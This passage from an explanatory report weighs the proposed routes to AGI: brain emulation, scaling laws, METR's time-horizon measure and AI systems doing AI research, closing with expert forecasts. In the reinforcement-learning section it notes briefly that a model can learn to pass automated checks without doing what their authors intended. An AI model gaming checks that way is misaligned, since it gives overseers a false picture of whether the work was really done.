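As evidence, the AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar American government programme in the 1980s that sought broad advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals. It also cites a survey in which 84 per cent of AI researchers said that neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI. Both are evidence about whether particular methods will work and don't suggest that every method must fail.

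## The proposed routes to AGI and the evidence for each

Even if no theorem rules out AGI, people who expect it still have to explain how to build it. They have proposed three main routes: copying a human brain into a computer, training larger neural networks, and using AI systems to do AI research. Companies put nearly all their AGI spending into the last two. These overlap because the AI systems that do the research are trained neural networks.

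### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation would be a program that reproduces the workings of a brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the route in a 2008 roadmap. Researchers would scan a brain, interpret the scan as a network of working parts, and simulate the network on a computer. They would need a good enough account of the parts but not a theory of intelligence.

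To scan a brain, researchers cut it into slices about two thousand times thinner than a hair, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace the neurons from one slice to the next. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024, a group called FlyWire published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Between those dates, the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, a map of a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would be finished around 2107. That estimate is weak because it rests on only two maps, and a faster microscope could quickly change the rate.

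The MICrONS project, which published its results in April 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Photographing it took nearly six months. A human brain is about 1.2 million times as large as that sample and would take about 600,000 years to photograph at the same speed. Finishing in ten years would require 60,000 times as much equipment, or equipment that works 60,000 times as fast.

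Interpreting the scan may be harder. A connectome shows where neurons connect, but not exactly how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or how hormones and other chemicals alter the circuit. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, and nobody has turned it into a simulation that does everything the worm does. Before slicing the mouse's brain tissue, the MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while it watched films, so others can now check what they can infer about a neuron's behaviour from its connections.

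In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to simulate the whole fly brain, applying the same simple rule to every neuron. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube became active, as they do in a real fly. Wiring alone therefore explains some reflexes, but it is much less likely to be enough for memory, which depends on connections that change.

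Computing power may be the smallest obstacle. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections. A simulation that updates each one a thousand times a second, with ten calculations per update, needs 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which the fastest supercomputers can already do. But a simulation that has to include the chemistry inside each cell could need many thousands of times more.

### Larger networks and more data

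A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as the network, the training data and the computing power grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022:

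L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The loss can't fall below 1.69, however large N and D become, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D.

With 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81, which only halves the part of the error that training can remove. The model's uncertainty falls from about that of someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens to about that of someone choosing among six.

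Other researchers have since obtained somewhat different constants from the same data, but companies found such curves very useful. Few technologies have had such a regular measure of progress, and an engineer could train several small models, extend the curve and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

People want models with useful skills, and the loss is a poor measure of those. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on noticing a flaw in a mathematical proof, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Its average loss falls by only 0.00023, about a five-hundredth of the improvement in the example above. A model can therefore gain a valuable skill with almost no change in its loss, while memorising more facts, such as football results, can lower the loss a lot. The formula also covers only what people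 have written down.

Scores on tests of particular skills have a different weakness. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's view that developers can raise these scores by using large amounts of suitable data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model that needs a million examples to learn a game shows less intelligence than a child who needs three. On that definition, a larger model with more skills may be no closer to AGI.

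In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model can therefore go beyond imitating text and discover methods that are not in its data. This has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. A model can also learn to pass the checks without doing what the people who wrote them wanted.

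METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, gave models some of these less checkable tasks in November 2026. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So this route will work only if skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement or someone finds a way to train judgement directly, and neither is proven.

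### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for a progress measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
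2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has the form

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, and the 99 per cent horizon is a ninety-ninth of it. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then be 80 per cent reliable on four-hour tasks, but 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

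| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

These figures are less exact than they look. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes until METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The table's values for models up to Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

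The measure describes the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish much faster than a person would. METR times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a newly hired professional two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less. Almost all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers.

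METR published the Mythos result in May, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few long tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks available, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate greatly.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the same problem with Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low.

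*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with tasks that were far longer or more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially but were getting harder to measure.

### From sixteen hours to a month

A person who works full time puts in about 167 hours a month. If a horizon of h hours doubles every D months, it reaches 167 hours after

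D × log₂(167/h) months

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four. Starting from the Mythos result gives:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 14 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 17 months | 30 months |
| 55 hours (top of the interval) | 6 months | 11 months |
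| 4 hours (80% reliability) | 22 months | 38 months |

Counting from March 2026, the central estimates fall between May 2027 and March 2028. Several things could make them wrong:

- The scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore cheap, and nobody knows how hard the step from 16 to 167 hours is.
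- The starting point may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling, that would move the dates by about five months either way.
- The money may stop growing. Progress has depended on rapid increases in spending on chips, which can't outpace the rest of the economy for ever.
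- Companies or governments may decide to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in September.
- AI may speed up its own development, which would bring the dates forward.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A model with twice the horizon of another is better at METR's tasks, but it is not twice as capable, so an exponential curve on METR's chart does not show that capability itself is growing exponentially. Given this objection, we can still predict when a model will finish a month-long programming task, but we can't read a date for AGI off the chart.

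### The same measure on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with what AI companies report about their own work. He calculated that AI systems are 80 per cent reliable on real research tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He thinks the main reason for the gap is that tests use tidy problems with clear answers, while real work is messy.

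Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap still comes from whose time is counted, since METR times newcomers and an expert can sometimes be up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold difference would not explain a factor of 33.

If horizons on real work doubled as fast as horizons on tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that horizons on real work are growing more slowly. We can roughly check this with figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

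If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's curve to them, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2.4 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. Both sides can cite the same data, because OpenAI's agents quickly got better at finishing long tasks some of the time but hardly became more dependable on short ones. The 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data, so the fit alone would be weak evidence for them, but they agree with Naam's.

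Another weakness of OpenAI's data is that researchers choose which jobs to give the agents. They may hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI gives a similar warning, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) avoided this problem by giving six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of test results. Tasks from one small research organisation are a narrow sample of human work. Still, if the best models can't yet do the jobs at Epoch, they don't meet our definition of AGI.

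### AI that does AI research

People who expect AGI soon mostly rely on the third route. If AI systems can do AI research, they might make the remaining advances themselves, and each improved system would speed up work on the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. No company says it has achieved this.

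Companies report milestones on the way, using their own definitions. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

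The agents' success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. Staff said that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet in October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. These answers are only opinions, but they would be surprising if the agents were useless.

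The only close look by outsiders is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

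They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attribute about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. On the simplest reading, research without AI would have moved at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI made it about two-thirds faster than that. This would fit Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

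In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but both numbers could be right. If AI does 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes about half the time. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the whole job would go only 2.2 times as fast.

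Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it.

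The comparison may also mislead. METR says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI had richer data and found much less acceleration. On its version of Epoch's index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the leading models since late 2024.

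### When a feedback loop speeds up

A doubling of speed does not guarantee a runaway process. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop one generation of models, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. Everything then depends on how much harder each generation is than the last:

- If each one takes 1.2 times as much work, the development times are 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and they keep shrinking.
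- If each one takes twice as much work, the times are 12, 16 and 21 months. Progress slows down even though AI helps more every time.

In the first case, an infinite number of generations would fit into five years, so some limit that the calculation leaves out must eventually slow progress. Experiments take computing time no matter how clever the experimenter is, and factories need years to produce more chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project and that it was not confident in its assessment.

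The loop also mainly improves abilities that researchers can measure. If AI systems get better at raising test scores but not at judging which questions matter, faster research could produce systems that excel at programming and mathematics but leave the judgement problem unsolved.

### The case that current methods will not get there

In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents, most of them AI researchers, doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That figure is a share of people, so the average chance they would give it need not be 24 per cent. If the doubters put the chance at 20 per cent and everyone else put it at 60 per cent, the average would be about 30 per cent. The survey's wording also leaves it unclear whether models that learn by reinforcement and run programs count as scaled-up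 versions of current approaches.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text misses most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He would instead train networks to predict how a situation will develop and to use those predictions to plan.

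LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it gets through 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. To get through 1,000 steps half the time, it needs an error rate below 0.07 per cent. This assumes that the model can't recover from mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it, which helps explain why horizons have grown so quickly. The argument is much stronger for work where mistakes don't show up until months later.

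Gary Marcus has raised the related problem of reliability for years. The nearly flat 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI supports him, since an employer can't leave a job to a system that fails one short task in five. In September 2026, he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

Continual learning may be the most important gap. A company normally fixes the strengths of a model's connections when training ends, so the model does not learn from its work as an employee does. It can keep notes and read them later, but someone who has only read notes about a job is rarely as good as someone who has done it for a year. Developers could retrain the model on its experience, but training on new material tends to damage what a network has already learned. Longer notes might be enough. If not, models could keep passing entry-level tests without ever matching an experienced employee.

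LeCun and Marcus both think that people can eventually build machines with human-level intelligence. They argue that the current approach will fail, as Szilard's beryllium did, and each proposes another. Showing that no route exists would require one of the impossibility arguments, which have serious gaps. The failure of the current approach would still greatly affect when AGI arrives, because AGI would have to wait for a discovery that nobody can schedule.

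### How far apart the forecasts are

Some people say that AGI has already arrived. Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, released in 2023, was a form of AGI. The claim stood to help his case, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI differently from other products. Fletcher and Khan also mention Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who has said that Claude programs about as well as the company's best engineers. But a machine that matched every programmer would still not do the full range of human intellectual work if it could not, for example, run a shop.

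Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, has suggested a better test for what he prefers to call transformative AI. An AI system passes in a given job if an employer tries it out and hires it without knowing it is an AI. AI becomes transformative when it can pass in half of all jobs, weighted by pay, which nobody has shown any system can do.

Others expect extreme change very soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in November that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. thezvi's later post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under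 50 per cent.

A September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others was more tentative. It mentions extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. That date is close to the slower dates in the table above, and the extrapolations have the same weaknesses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are much more cautious. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. Together, these answers suggest a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. However, the institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so someone could expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and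 still answer 2050.

Much of the spread comes from such differences. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for automating all human labour was 2116. A machine that outperformed people at every task could do their work, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people understood the questions. But Sarma and colleagues find that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

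### The four questions in late 2026

| Question | Brain emulation | Trained models, including those that do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Does a known law forbid it? | No | No |
| Does a working specimen exist? | The brain itself, and simulations of a few fly reflexes | The brain shows that matter can be generally intelligent, but no trained model yet does the full range of human work |
| Is there a route with named missing steps? | Yes: much faster scanning, and a way to tell from a scan how each connection works and changes | Partly: researchers can name continual learning, reliability and judgement, but disagree about whether more training would supply them |
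| Is there a progress measure, and is it moving? | Neurons mapped, which is rising slowly | Time horizons on checkable tasks, which are rising quickly, and reliability on real work, which is rising much more slowly |

The answers for trained models are better than those for the chain reaction in 1938, but worse than those in March 1939, when physicists knew that k had to exceed 1. AI researchers have several measures but haven't agreed what value of any of them would mean AGI. Their best measure also leaves out judgement, much as pounds per horsepower left out balance.

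Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if an AI system independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated. Anthropic reports that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research in August. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, and it would be stronger evidence if a second laboratory obtained a similar one using the same definition.
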